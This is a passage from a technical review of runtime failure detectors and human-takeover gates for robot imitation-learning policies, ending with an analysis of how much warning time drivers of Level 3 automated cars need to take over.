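When Xu and colleagues drew 256 plans per step, the calculation took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs only one plan per step. It divides the mismatch by the robot's average speed, because the same mismatch matters more in slow, precise work. It then smooths the result over time, because only persistent replanning suggests failure.

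### Smooth, confident and wrong

Most of these scores do worst when a policy produces steady, confident actions in a state it has no basis for handling. Agia and colleagues built tests in which the robots mostly failed this way, for instance by stalling or drifting off. Plan inconsistency detected only 44% of those failures. An ensemble does no better if its members make the same mistake.

Novelty scores help when the scene looks unusual, but a failure can also occur while the input looks ordinary. *ActFovea* (2026) gives the example of a frozen camera feed. The policy keeps receiving an ordinary image and making consistent plans while the real scene changes. A nearly still image doesn't prove that the feed has frozen, because the robot may be pausing as it should.

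One remedy is to check whether the robot is making progress on the task. Agia and colleagues used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to judge whether the robot was failing. They gave it a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. Their combined system, Sentinel, raises an alarm when either this check or STAC fires. Combining the two increased detection of the steady failures to 93% and raised false alarms by 7 percentage points.

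The model they used in 2024 took 14 seconds on average to answer. They argue that a lack of progress is rarely urgent, which is fair for a robot arm stalled above a table. A car smoothly following the wrong lane marking toward a barrier is making the same kind of error, but even a one-second answer might come too late.

Another remedy is for the monitor to find moments in stored successful runs that resemble the present one and check whether the actions taken then resemble what the policy is about to do. A smooth motion that doesn't fit the scene then scores badly. This method will also flag a good solution that nobody demonstrated, and it can accept a wrong action if the cameras don't show the relevant difference, such as an object a few centimetres lower than usual.

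### Setting the threshold

Most recent detectors set their threshold by split conformal prediction, which needs only successful runs. For a false alarm rate $\alpha$ per run, the procedure is:

1. Run the finished policy until there are $n$ successful runs that played no part in training.
2. Record the highest score in each run and sort these peaks from lowest to highest.
3. Use the peak at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold.

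With 50 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 49th-lowest peak, which is the second highest. If a new successful run is statistically interchangeable with the 50 old ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. With ten runs, even setting the threshold at the highest peak only limits this probability to 1/11, or 9%, so a small calibration set can't guarantee a very low false-alarm rate.

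A single threshold can be too loose for quiet parts of a task and too tight for busy ones. Xu and colleagues instead vary the threshold over the run, using $\eta_t = \mu_t + h_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin from the same calibration.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. Agia and colleagues point out that a similar guarantee about detecting failures would require examples of failures. The false-alarm guarantee also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, which *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states as a condition. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several things that break this condition in practice, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and operators who change how they work.

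Xu and colleagues calibrated failure detectors on familiar conditions, then gave a two-armed robot a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula, or a towel of a new colour. Most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of those successes were so slow and jerky that perhaps they should have counted as failures. Even so, the detectors exceeded their promised false alarm rate in the unfamiliar conditions they would be installed to catch.

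### Why most alarms can be false

A rate per run also differs from a rate per check, and the difference is large in long operation. Suppose a system really leaves its coverage once in ten hours. A monitor checks it once a second and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of checks. Ten hours contain 36,000 checks, so the operator gets

$$36{,}000 \times 0.001 = 36$$

false alarms for each real departure. Even if the monitor never misses the real one, only 1 alarm in 37 is genuine, or 2.7%. A false call comes every 17 minutes or so. To bring the ratio down to one false alarm per real departure, the error rate would have to be 1 in 36,000 checks.

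The 0.1% figure is realistic, since Zheng and colleagues set their threshold so that about 0.1% of frames in successful calibration runs exceed it. Their robot responds to an alarm by moving back to an earlier safe position and trying again, so a false alarm takes some time but doesn't need anyone's attention. A gate that interrupts a person needs a much lower rate, particularly since people who get many false alarms may stop responding to alarms.

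The standard remedy is persistence, which means calling the human only after several alarming checks in a row. If errors on successive checks were independent, the probability of two errors in a row would be $0.001^2$, or one in a million. The expected number of false alarms in ten hours would fall from 36 to 0.036, about one in 280 hours. The added delay looks small, since a monitor that flags 90% of checks during a real departure would take 2.3 checks on average to produce two alarms in a row, compared with 1.1 to produce one.

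But the errors are rarely independent. If low sun causes a false reading, it is likely to cause another a second later. The table gives the expected number of false alarms in ten hours for different degrees of correlation. The overall rate of false readings stays at 0.1%, and an unbroken run of them counts as one alarm.

| Chance that a false reading continues at the next check | One reading is enough | Two in a row | Five in a row |
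|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 36 | 0.04 | almost 0 |
| 50% | 18 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

At 90%, the false readings come in a few long episodes, and waiting for five in a row removes only a third of them. The wait also adds at least four seconds of delay. A deviation that starts at a tenth of the limit and grows 5% per step, at ten steps per second, reaches the limit in only 4.7 seconds.

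Longer waits help when an alarm flickers, but ruling out a false alarm with a lasting cause takes a different kind of evidence. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) passes each statistical alarm to a vision-language model, which discards harmless anomalies. Requiring two signals to agree cuts false alarms most when the signals err for different reasons, but it misses any failure that only one of them detects. Sentinel instead accepts an alarm from either signal, which catches more failures but can produce a false alarm rate as high as the sum of the two signals' rates.

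### What detectors have achieved

On a real robot pushing a chair, Agia and colleagues tested their detectors on ten failed runs and ten successful ones, after calibrating on ten other successes:

| Detector | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the policy's outputs | 60% | 10% | 10.7 s |
| Plan inconsistency (STAC) | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
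| Vision-language progress check | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (either of the last two) | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

Ten runs are too few to rule out luck, since a detector that catches only 74% of failures would catch all ten about one time in twenty. In the simulated box-closing task, with familiar and unfamiliar boxes together, Sentinel again detected every failure but gave false alarms in 13% of successful runs. STAC alone detected 99% of failures, with 6% false alarms.

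FAIL-Detect, the method of Xu and colleagues, got more modest results. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. The best score for each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages use whichever score turned out best in each setting, so anyone who must choose one score beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy. STAC did much worse here than in its original tests. In the simulated tasks, it often raised an alarm only after a successful run would have finished.

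By late 2026 several newer detectors had appeared. *ReAP* (2026) combines a component that recognises failure in the current scene with one that predicts whether the planned action will lead to trouble, and it raises an alarm if either does. It compared this with older methods on three real tasks. Among them were FIPER, the combination of unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, and SAFE, another learned detector. These are the balanced accuracies, in per cent:

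| Detector | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 61 | 72 | 55 |
| Random network distillation | 66 | 72 | 70 |
| logpZO | 65 | 89 | 63 |
| FIPER | 51 | 76 | 80 |
| SAFE | 69 | 89 | 68 |
| ReAP | 71 | 90 | 80 |

ReAP ranked first or tied for first on every task, but its 71% on cloth could, for example, mean missing 29% of failures and interrupting 29% of successes. The ranking of the other detectors changes with the task. FIPER tied for the best result on cubes but was close to chance on cloth, so a detector's good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

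*ActProbe* (2026) found that different kinds of detectors caught different failures. Its detector measures how much overlapping action plans differ and how large the planned movements are, because oversized corrections often come before a failure. On one simulated benchmark, it caught most of the failures that SAFE and a novelty detector caught, and some that both missed.

Average detection time can also mislead, because researchers usually compute it only over the failures a detector caught. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector that goes off at the start of every run would have an excellent average time despite being useless.

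Most of these tests also contain far more failures than a working system would. In ReAP's tasks, the policy failed in 25% to 50% of runs. If a robot fails in 5 runs out of 100, and its detector catches all five but gives false alarms in 10% of the successful runs, the operator gets 5 real calls and 9.5 false ones. If the robot improves until it fails once in 100 runs, the same detector produces almost ten false calls for each real one.

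Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of a takeover and the benefit of a rescue. If each takeover costs $c$, a successful rescue saves $L$, and a share $p$ of alarms are real, then acting on alarms is worthwhile only if $pL > c$. At 1 real alarm in 37, a rescue has to save more than 37 times the cost of a takeover. *RESCUE* (2026) measured this balance directly by restoring a robot and its policy to saved moments, trying different interventions from each, and comparing the cost of finishing the task. It used 1,562 runs and 128,340 such branches. Some monitors that scored best on conventional measures of detection and timing did more harm than good once the comparison included false alarms, the rarity of failures and the cost of intervening. The value of an alarm also depended on which intervention was available.

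### From SafeDAgger to ThriftyDAgger

Meanwhile, researchers in interactive imitation learning had worked on the gate. The original DAgger, from Ross and colleagues, had hardly any gate, since a weighted coin toss chose between the expert's action and the policy's at each step of training. This is harmless when the expert is a program, but a human driver gets misleading feedback when their steering takes effect only some of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that this feels like a lag in the controls and leads people to overcorrect.

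SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced, replaced the coin with a prediction. A second network learns from labelled examples whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a threshold:

$$\|\pi(o_t) - \pi^*(o_t)\|^2 > \tau$$

They set $\tau$ at 0.0025, or 5% of full steering lock, which marked roughly 20% of the initial examples as unsafe. The expert drives whenever the network predicts a difference above $\tau$, and the policy gets control back as soon as it no longer does.

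With this gate, a cloned policy that couldn't drive reliably on its own completed its test laps in a racing simulator. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. This expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car and could take over within one frame. The result shows that the predictions were good enough to choose the right moments to hand over control, but not whether a person could have used them.

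HG-DAgger (2018), short for human-gated DAgger, lets a person decide when to take control and when to return it. The driver watches, turns the wheel to take control when the situation looks unsafe, keeps uninterrupted control for as long as necessary and presses a button to hand it back. Kelly and colleagues tried this in a real car on a road with simulated parked cars. In equal amounts of test driving, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions or road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures. The researchers caution that there was too little driving for firm statistical conclusions.

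The method requires someone to watch the whole time, and people are poor at watching for rare events. Kelly and colleagues rule it out wherever an expert can't recognise danger and react quickly. They also proposed a way to later automate the decision to hand over control. They logged the ensemble's uncertainty each time the driver took over, then set a threshold by averaging the last quarter of the log, which came from the best-trained policies. This threshold separated free road from obstacles almost as well as any other value they tried.

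LazyDAgger returned to letting the software ask, and dealt with SafeDAgger's habit of switching back and forth. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the burden on the human as

$$B = L \cdot C + D,$$

where $C$ is the number of switches in either direction, $L$ is the time each switch takes and $D$ is the number of actions the human performs. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost $20L+20$. Two takeovers of ten actions cost only $4L+20$. If a switch takes as long as ten actions, that is 220 against 60 for the same amount of help.

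LazyDAgger makes human takeovers longer and less frequent by using a stricter test for returning control to the policy than for handing it to the human. While the policy is in control, the gate can only predict how far the human's action would differ from the policy's, and control passes to the human if the prediction exceeds $\beta_H$. Once the human is acting, the gate can measure the difference exactly by running the policy in the background. The policy resumes only when the measured difference falls below a smaller value, $\beta_R$. Engineers call this gap between the thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

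On three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger needed 46% to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. On a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a cloth, LazyDAgger succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with 21 switches in total, while SafeDAgger succeeded in 2 of 10 with 53. The human performed 43 actions with LazyDAgger and 34 with SafeDAgger. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the gate never triggered, although the policy's action was far from the right one. Hysteresis can't prevent these failures, because it only affects what happens after the gate triggers.

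ThriftyDAgger, also from 2021, changed the reasons for asking. Its authors argue that the distance between the policy's action and the human's is a poor guide to danger, since a large difference is harmless while a gripper moves through empty air and a small one can ruin a grasp. Their gate requests help if

$$\mathrm{Novelty}(s_t) > \delta_h \quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{Risk}(s_t,a_t) > \beta_h,$$

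where novelty is the variance within an ensemble. It returns control only when the policy's action is close to the human's and the risk is below a stricter threshold, the median over states the robot has visited.

The supervisor sets a budget instead of tuning these thresholds by hand. With a budget of 1%, each request threshold is the value that 1% of previously visited states exceed. Since either test can trigger a request, the total can approach twice the budget. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

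That experiment compared all four gates using a simulated arm that threaded a ring over a peg. The last two columns count only successful runs with help available.

| Gate | Success without help | Success with help | Takeovers per run | Human actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 4.0 | 19.5 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 1.7 | 12.6 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.2 | 17.1 |
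| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.4 | 21.3 |

LazyDAgger again interrupted less often than SafeDAgger, but here it succeeded less often with human help. Human monitoring and ThriftyDAgger both achieved full success, with similar numbers of takeovers.

The methods differed in how much attention they demanded when ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With the machine-gated methods, people also played a card-matching game between the robots' requests for help. With HG-DAgger, they only watched the robots. People completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and found 33 pairs of cards. They completed 5.1 tasks with both HG-DAgger and LazyDAgger, and found 21 pairs with LazyDAgger. SafeDAgger interrupted people 22 times on average, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger, and they completed only 3.0 tasks with it.

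These studies cover only tasks that can pause while control changes hands. *LazyDAgger* states this assumption explicitly, and the simulated robots in the user study stood idle until their supervisor got to them. A well-timed request for help is much less useful when the machine can't stop and wait.

### AutoIntervene

In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) built a gate that switches control of real two-armed robots between the AI system and a human operator. The gate measures how similar the scene and proposed action, taken together, are to stored successful runs. It uses one test for calling the operator and another for returning control to the system.

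The memory holds every moment of the policy's training trajectories. Each entry contains an embedding of the image from each of three cameras, along with the next 40 recorded actions. The policy plans 100 actions at a time, and the monitor compares the first 40 with the memory.

1. It scores how much each stored moment resembles the present scene. The score is the lowest similarity over the cameras, $s_t(m) = \min_c \mathrm{sim}(e_t^{(c)}, e^{(c)})$, so a good match from overhead can't hide a bad one at the wrist. The monitor keeps the 16 best entries.
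2. For each arm $g$, it measures how far the planned actions are from the actions stored in those entries:

$$d_g = \sqrt{\sum_{h=1}^{40}\,\sum_{j \in g}\left(\frac{a_{h,j}-b_{h,j}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

Here $a_{h,j}$ is the planned command for joint or gripper $j$ at step $h$, and $b_{h,j}$ is the stored one. Dividing by $\sigma_j$, the usual spread of that command in the recordings, puts all the joints on the same scale. For each arm, the method averages the three smallest distances, and the larger of the two averages is the action risk. The visual support is the average visual similarity of the three entries that produced the larger average. The method accepts the plan if the visual support is high enough and the action risk, averaged over the last five checks, is low enough. It doesn't average the visual support across checks, so a sudden change in the scene affects the decision immediately.

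The monitor searches more of its memory when an operator is in control than when the policy is. While the policy is in control, the monitor searches only short windows in 16 stored trajectories, and these windows can only move forward, because a scene can look the same at two stages of a task. An operator may undo a step or complete one, so the monitor searches the whole memory while the operator is in control.

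The thresholds come from six demonstrations per task that Tang and Zhi kept out of both the training data and the memory. They ran the monitor on these recordings in each of its two modes and took percentiles of the scores:

| Who is in control | Visual support must be at least | Action risk must be at most | Checks per second | Control switches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | 5 | 2 rejections in a row |
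| Operator | 30th percentile | 70th percentile | 30 | 2 acceptances in a row |

The policy has to match the demonstrations much better to regain control than to keep it. The stricter percentiles mostly determine when it regains control. The persistence requirement adds little there because two checks are only a thirtieth of a second apart.

The percentiles don't predict the false alarm rate. If the gate rejected 5% of checks at random in normal operation, two rejections in a row would occur about every 84 seconds. At 10%, the most the two tests could reject together on the calibration data, there would be a false call every 22 seconds. Tang and Zhi observed none in ten undisturbed runs of up to a minute each. The policy's scores in normal operation were presumably better than those on the held-out recordings, so anyone copying these settings would need to measure the false alarm rate on their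 own robot.

Tang and Zhi tested the gate itself on the lid-opening stage of a packing task. In ten runs they moved the box five centimetres, which made the grasp fail, and in another ten they left it alone. They ran LazyDAgger's gate and two settings of RND-DAgger on the same policy. RND-DAgger passes control to a human and back according to a single threshold on random network distillation.

| Gate | Failures followed by a proper call | Calls that were proper | Recoveries followed by a proper return | Returns that were proper | Undisturbed runs with a false call |
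|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 0% | no returns | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, short wait before return | 80% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, long wait before return | 80% | 16% | 75% | 12% | 90% |

LazyDAgger never gave control back because the policy's proposed actions stayed far from the operator's throughout the recovery. RND-DAgger did return control after a long wait, but a small rise in novelty then pushed the score back over the same threshold and triggered another call to the operator, which the wait had only delayed.

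Removing parts of AutoIntervene showed what each signal contributed. Without the visual support signal, it missed every displaced box because the policy's planned motion still resembled the recorded ones. Plan-consistency scores also miss this kind of smooth, confident failure. Without the action risk signal, it still caught 90% of failures, but only 56% of recoveries led to a proper return of control, since the scene could look right again before the policy's plan was right.

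In another test, the target object sat lower than usual but looked nearly the same to the cameras, and the robot kept grasping above it. The forward-moving windows caught this indirectly, because each failed attempt moved them further along the stored runs until they reached the end. By then the robot had, in effect, used up the time in which a successful run would have finished. The gate counts reaching the end as a rejection, and it called the operator in all ten runs, compared with three of ten when the windows stayed fixed.

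On seven complete tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a lidded box, the policy initially succeeded in 31% of unassisted runs on average. After two rounds of retraining on the operator's takeovers, it reached 80% when AutoIntervene had chosen when to switch and 69% when the operator had. AutoIntervene also used less operator time, 123 seconds per task compared with 180. However, manual switching did slightly better on two of the seven tasks. On two longer tasks, three rounds with AutoIntervene raised success from 28% to 88% on one and from 8% to 48% on the other.

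These are strong results for a robot on a bench, but the comparison of gates covers only one stage of one task with one kind of disturbance. Tang and Zhi also had to adapt the rival gates to their own policy. A call counted as proper even if it came up to three seconds after the failed grasp. That delay matters less for a box that stays where it is than for a car, which travels 90 metres in that time at 30 metres per second.

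## Setting the time a driver gets to take over

At Level 3, the driver may be reading or typing when the system approaches a limit, so the takeover request has to come early enough for them to resume driving. A designer who sets this time budget needs to know how long drivers take, above all the slow ones.

### From the request to the first input

Between the request and the first deliberate input, a driver has to do several things, some of them at the same time:

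1. Notice the request, by hearing a tone, feeling a vibration or seeing a message.
2. Look up from the phone or book to the road.
3. Understand what is wrong, for instance that a crashed car is blocking the lane.
4. Choose what to do. For a lane change, this includes checking that the next lane is free.
5. Put down whatever they are holding and move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals.
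6. Steer or brake.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, describe much the same sequence. They list measurements researchers take along the way, such as the time until the driver's eyes reach the road and the time until the hands reach the wheel. They also cite an experiment in which moving the arms into the driving position took longer than noticing and understanding the request, especially when the hands had far to go. A clearer alarm can shorten the early steps, but not the time a driver needs to move a laptop off their knees.

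### What speeds drivers up or slows them down

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies gave 520 mean takeover times, one for each experimental condition, and all but 34 conditions included a takeover request. The means average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest comes from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown.

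Each of these 520 figures is the average for a group of drivers, although Liang and colleagues and others have described them as 520 takeovers. Their standard deviation of 1.45 seconds is therefore the spread between experimental conditions, not between drivers. Individual drivers can take far longer than any of these averages.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of each influence in more than one way. They used experiments that had compared two conditions directly, such as a handheld and a mounted screen, while keeping everything else the same. They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means, allowing for differences between studies. A plus sign means a slower takeover.

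| Condition | Direct comparisons | Model of all the means |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hands | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Taking over for the second time, not the first | −1.00 s | no estimate |
| Getting a request instead of none | −0.58 s | no estimate |
| Hearing the request instead of only seeing it | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
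| Feeling a vibration instead of only seeing the request | −1.41 s | −0.35 s |
| Being able to expect the request | −0.54 s | no estimate |
| Having the eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | no estimate |
| Having other traffic around | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Having a longer budget, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |

The direct comparisons for sound, vibration, expectation, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. The model's figure for vibration is the effect of adding vibration to a sound.

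In the model, each effect multiplies the takeover time rather than adding a fixed amount. A handheld device makes the takeover 26% longer, which adds 0.56 seconds in an emergency where the driver would otherwise need 2.15 seconds, and 0.9 seconds in a low-urgency case where the same driver would need 3.43 seconds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers shouldn't be allowed handheld tasks if a request can be urgent, and that a mounted display may be safer. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a newer meta-analysis of 42 papers, similarly found that tasks occupying the eyes, mind and hands delayed drivers more than tasks occupying only the eyes and mind.

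Above all, the alert should not rely on a visual message, which a driver looking at a phone can easily miss. The choice among other alerts matters less. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, listed by Liang and colleagues, drivers talking on the phone took over in 2.56 seconds with a visual alert, 2.32 with a sound, 2.15 with a visual alert and vibration, and 2.22 with all three. These differences are small compared with the variation between takeovers, which had a standard deviation of about one second. In Zhang and colleagues' data, alerts that indicated where the hazard was did not noticeably shorten the average takeover time, though they may help drivers choose the right response.

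Practice makes drivers take over much faster, so the published averages understate how long a first takeover takes. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not a person's first. Someone who buys a Level 3 car may get their first request to take over after weeks of uneventful driving, and may respond about a second later than the practised participants.

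Age had no consistent effect, even though some of the studies compared drivers aged about 20 with drivers aged about 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by taking over promptly when they don't strictly have to, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis, which the Athens road safety observatory NRSO has summarised, differs from Zhang and colleagues' findings on two points. Takeover times were about 37% longer for urgent requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency made drivers faster. Times were also about 11% shorter for each step up in traffic volume, perhaps because heavier traffic keeps drivers more attentive. The disagreement on urgency may come from definitions. Zhang and colleagues defined urgency largely by how soon a collision would occur, whereas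 Sekadakis and Yannis estimated the effect of the time budget separately, at 1.8% more takeover time per extra second, so their urgency figure may reflect some other feature of the request. The disagreement on traffic is harder to explain, and until it is resolved, designers shouldn't shorten the budget in heavy traffic on the assumption that drivers will be quicker.

### Why drivers given longer take longer

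People respond more slowly when they have more time, even though their reflexes are the same. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala drew between a driver's ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. A driver with three seconds to a collision does whatever is fastest, while the same driver with ten seconds can check the mirrors, sit up properly and then take the wheel.

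The extra delay is usually much smaller than the extra time. Liang and colleagues list six experiments that report a mean takeover time for each of several budgets. Subtracting one from the other gives the time the average driver had left after the first input:

| Budgets tested | Mean takeover times | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s | 2.9, 4.1 s |
| 4.5, 7.5 s | 2.07, 1.91 s | 2.4, 5.6 s |
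| 4, 8 s | 2.28, 2.80 s | 1.7, 5.2 s |
| 4, 7 s | 1.75, 1.79 s | 2.3, 5.2 s |
| 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s | 3.0, 5.6, 7.4 s |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s | 0.9, 4.0, 7.5, 11.9 s |

In the last experiment, giving drivers 12 more seconds to take over made them only one second slower to do so. A short takeover time is therefore a poor design target, because it may only mean that the system alerted the driver late, and hurried drivers tend to brake and steer harder.

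Motivation can't make up for too little warning. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, cites an experiment in which drivers with two seconds' warning took 4.3 seconds on average to take over, more than two seconds too late. With 30 seconds' warning, they took 8.7 seconds in one scenario and 6.8 in another.

Takeover times from emergencies are a poor basis for planning routine handovers, such as leaving a motorway. Eriksson tested 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 miles per hour and told them to take over only when they felt it was safe. When they had nothing else to do, the median takeover time was 4.6 seconds and the slowest was 25.8 seconds. When they were reading a magazine, the median was 6.1 seconds and the slowest was 21.0 seconds.

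### Why the mean is the wrong design figure

Takeover times have a skewed distribution. Nobody can respond much faster than the average, but some people respond much more slowly. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, describes this reasonably well. Suppose that individual takeover times have a mean $m$ of 3 seconds and a standard deviation $s$ of 1.5 seconds. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the logarithm are then given by

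$$\sigma^2 = \ln\left(1+\frac{s^2}{m^2}\right) = \ln 1.25 \approx 0.223, \qquad \mu = \ln m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \approx 0.987,$$

and the share of takeovers that last longer than $t$ seconds is

$$P(T>t) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For $t=7$ the fraction in brackets is $(1.946-0.987)/0.472 = 2.03$, so about 2.1% of takeovers last longer than seven seconds. The same formula gives the rest of the distribution:

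| Share of takeovers that are slower | Takeover time | Distance travelled at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (median) | 2.7 s | 89 m |
| 41% (mean) | 3.0 s | 100 m |
| 5% | 5.8 s | 195 m |
| 1% | 8.1 s | 268 m |
| 0.1% | 11.6 s | 385 m |

A time budget equal to the mean would be too short for 41% of takeovers. Covering 99% takes about eight seconds, 2.7 times the mean, in which the car travels about 270 metres. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the lognormal would put only 0.4% of takeovers beyond seven seconds, about a fifth of the lognormal figure.

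A standard deviation of half the mean is realistic. Some studies reported only a median, so Zhang and colleagues used 14 studies that gave both to convert medians to means. In those studies, the mean was about 1.123 times the median. This is close to the ratio in the example, where the lognormal distribution gives $e^{\sigma^2/2} = 1.118$.

The calculation so far covers only the time until the driver's first input, and the driver still has to get around the obstacle or stop. If that takes two more seconds, a seven-second budget is too short whenever the driver takes more than five seconds to respond. This raises the share of takeovers that run out of time from 2% to 9%.

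Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, so the table doesn't apply unchanged to every budget. Suppose extending the budget from 7 to 15 seconds adds 1.35 seconds to the mean response time, and the standard deviation grows in proportion (Zhang and colleagues found that the two rise together, with a correlation of 0.82). The 99th percentile then rises from 8.1 to 11.7 seconds, but the share of drivers who respond too late falls from 2.1% to 0.2%.

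Some discussions of safe limits still use averages. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) gives an average of 2.72 seconds and describes it as the generally considered minimum for a driver to regain control safely. In that paper's road tests, two cars that were about to drift out of their lane signaled the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds beforehand. Both times are shorter than even the fastest group average that Zhang and colleagues found, 0.69 seconds.

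Eriksson argues for designing for the range of drivers and cites the ergonomics convention of fitting products to people between the 5th and 95th percentiles. That convention works for a seat, because someone too tall for it is merely uncomfortable. But if the time allowed is enough for only 95% of takeovers, one in 20 comes too late. However, Eriksson's slowest time of almost 26 seconds is not a good estimate of how long people need, because nothing in that experiment required them to hurry.

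### Fixed and adaptive budgets

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over. Eriksson traces this to two early studies. One tested four, six and eight seconds and found that drivers given eight did not differ significantly from people who had been driving manually. The other, by Gold and colleagues in 2013, concluded that drivers need at least seven seconds' warning. Liang and colleagues note that Gold and colleagues also found that drivers given seven seconds had a poor grasp of the situation around them.

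In their 2026 review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues found suggested budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. The suggestions differ partly because the experiments used different speeds, tasks and measures of success. One study found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80. Liang and colleagues therefore propose to calculate the budget for each takeover:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}.$$

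The buffer gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre without rushing and allows for errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues estimated its size by subtracting the typical takeover time from the suggested budget in ten experiments. The average buffer was 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

That figure depends heavily on which time budgets the experimenters tested. In 8 of the 11 experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the experimenters suggested a budget at least as long as the longest one they tested, so they might have suggested longer budgets if they had tested them. Leaving out the one 15-second recommendation lowers the average buffer to 5.3 seconds.

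Liang and colleagues also describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then slowly get worse once it is needlessly long. A driver who gets a request but sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and go back to their phone. Early requests also make people drive manually where the system could have continued.

The evidence for the falling side of the curve is much weaker than for the rising side, and Liang and colleagues present the curve as a qualitative sketch. In *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and found that the probability of a crash levelled off near zero above 10 seconds. This suggests that longer budgets add little safety, but not that they are dangerous. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving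 enable safer responses* compared requests 18 and 9 seconds before a collision and, as its title indicates, found the earlier one safer. In another study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The drawbacks of a long budget seem to be mainly in comfort, attention and traffic flow, so a designer who is unsure should choose a longer one.

A two-stage warning may avoid some of those drawbacks. The first signal tells the driver to get ready, and the second tells them to act. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites a study in which drivers preferred a gap of seven seconds between the two signals. When the gap was nine seconds, they paid more attention to what they had been doing before.

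Liang and colleagues tested 57 people in a driving simulator, on a simulated motorway at 100 km/h. Each person took over nine times to steer around a crash, with a time budget of seven seconds. Traffic density and the difficulty of a memory task each varied across three levels. Nobody crashed, but denser traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and less satisfaction, even though the budget was the same. Drivers did best, and felt safest, when five to six seconds remained after their first input.

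This result does not show that slower drivers would do equally well with a buffer of five to six seconds. The budget was fixed at seven seconds, so only drivers who responded within one to two seconds had that much time left. They may have done better because they were more alert rather than because they had more time. An experiment would have to vary the budget to separate the two explanations.

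After each takeover, the participants also moved a slider to indicate how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds. On average, their preferred budget was close to

$$0.86 \times \text{takeover time} + 6.14 \text{ seconds}.$$

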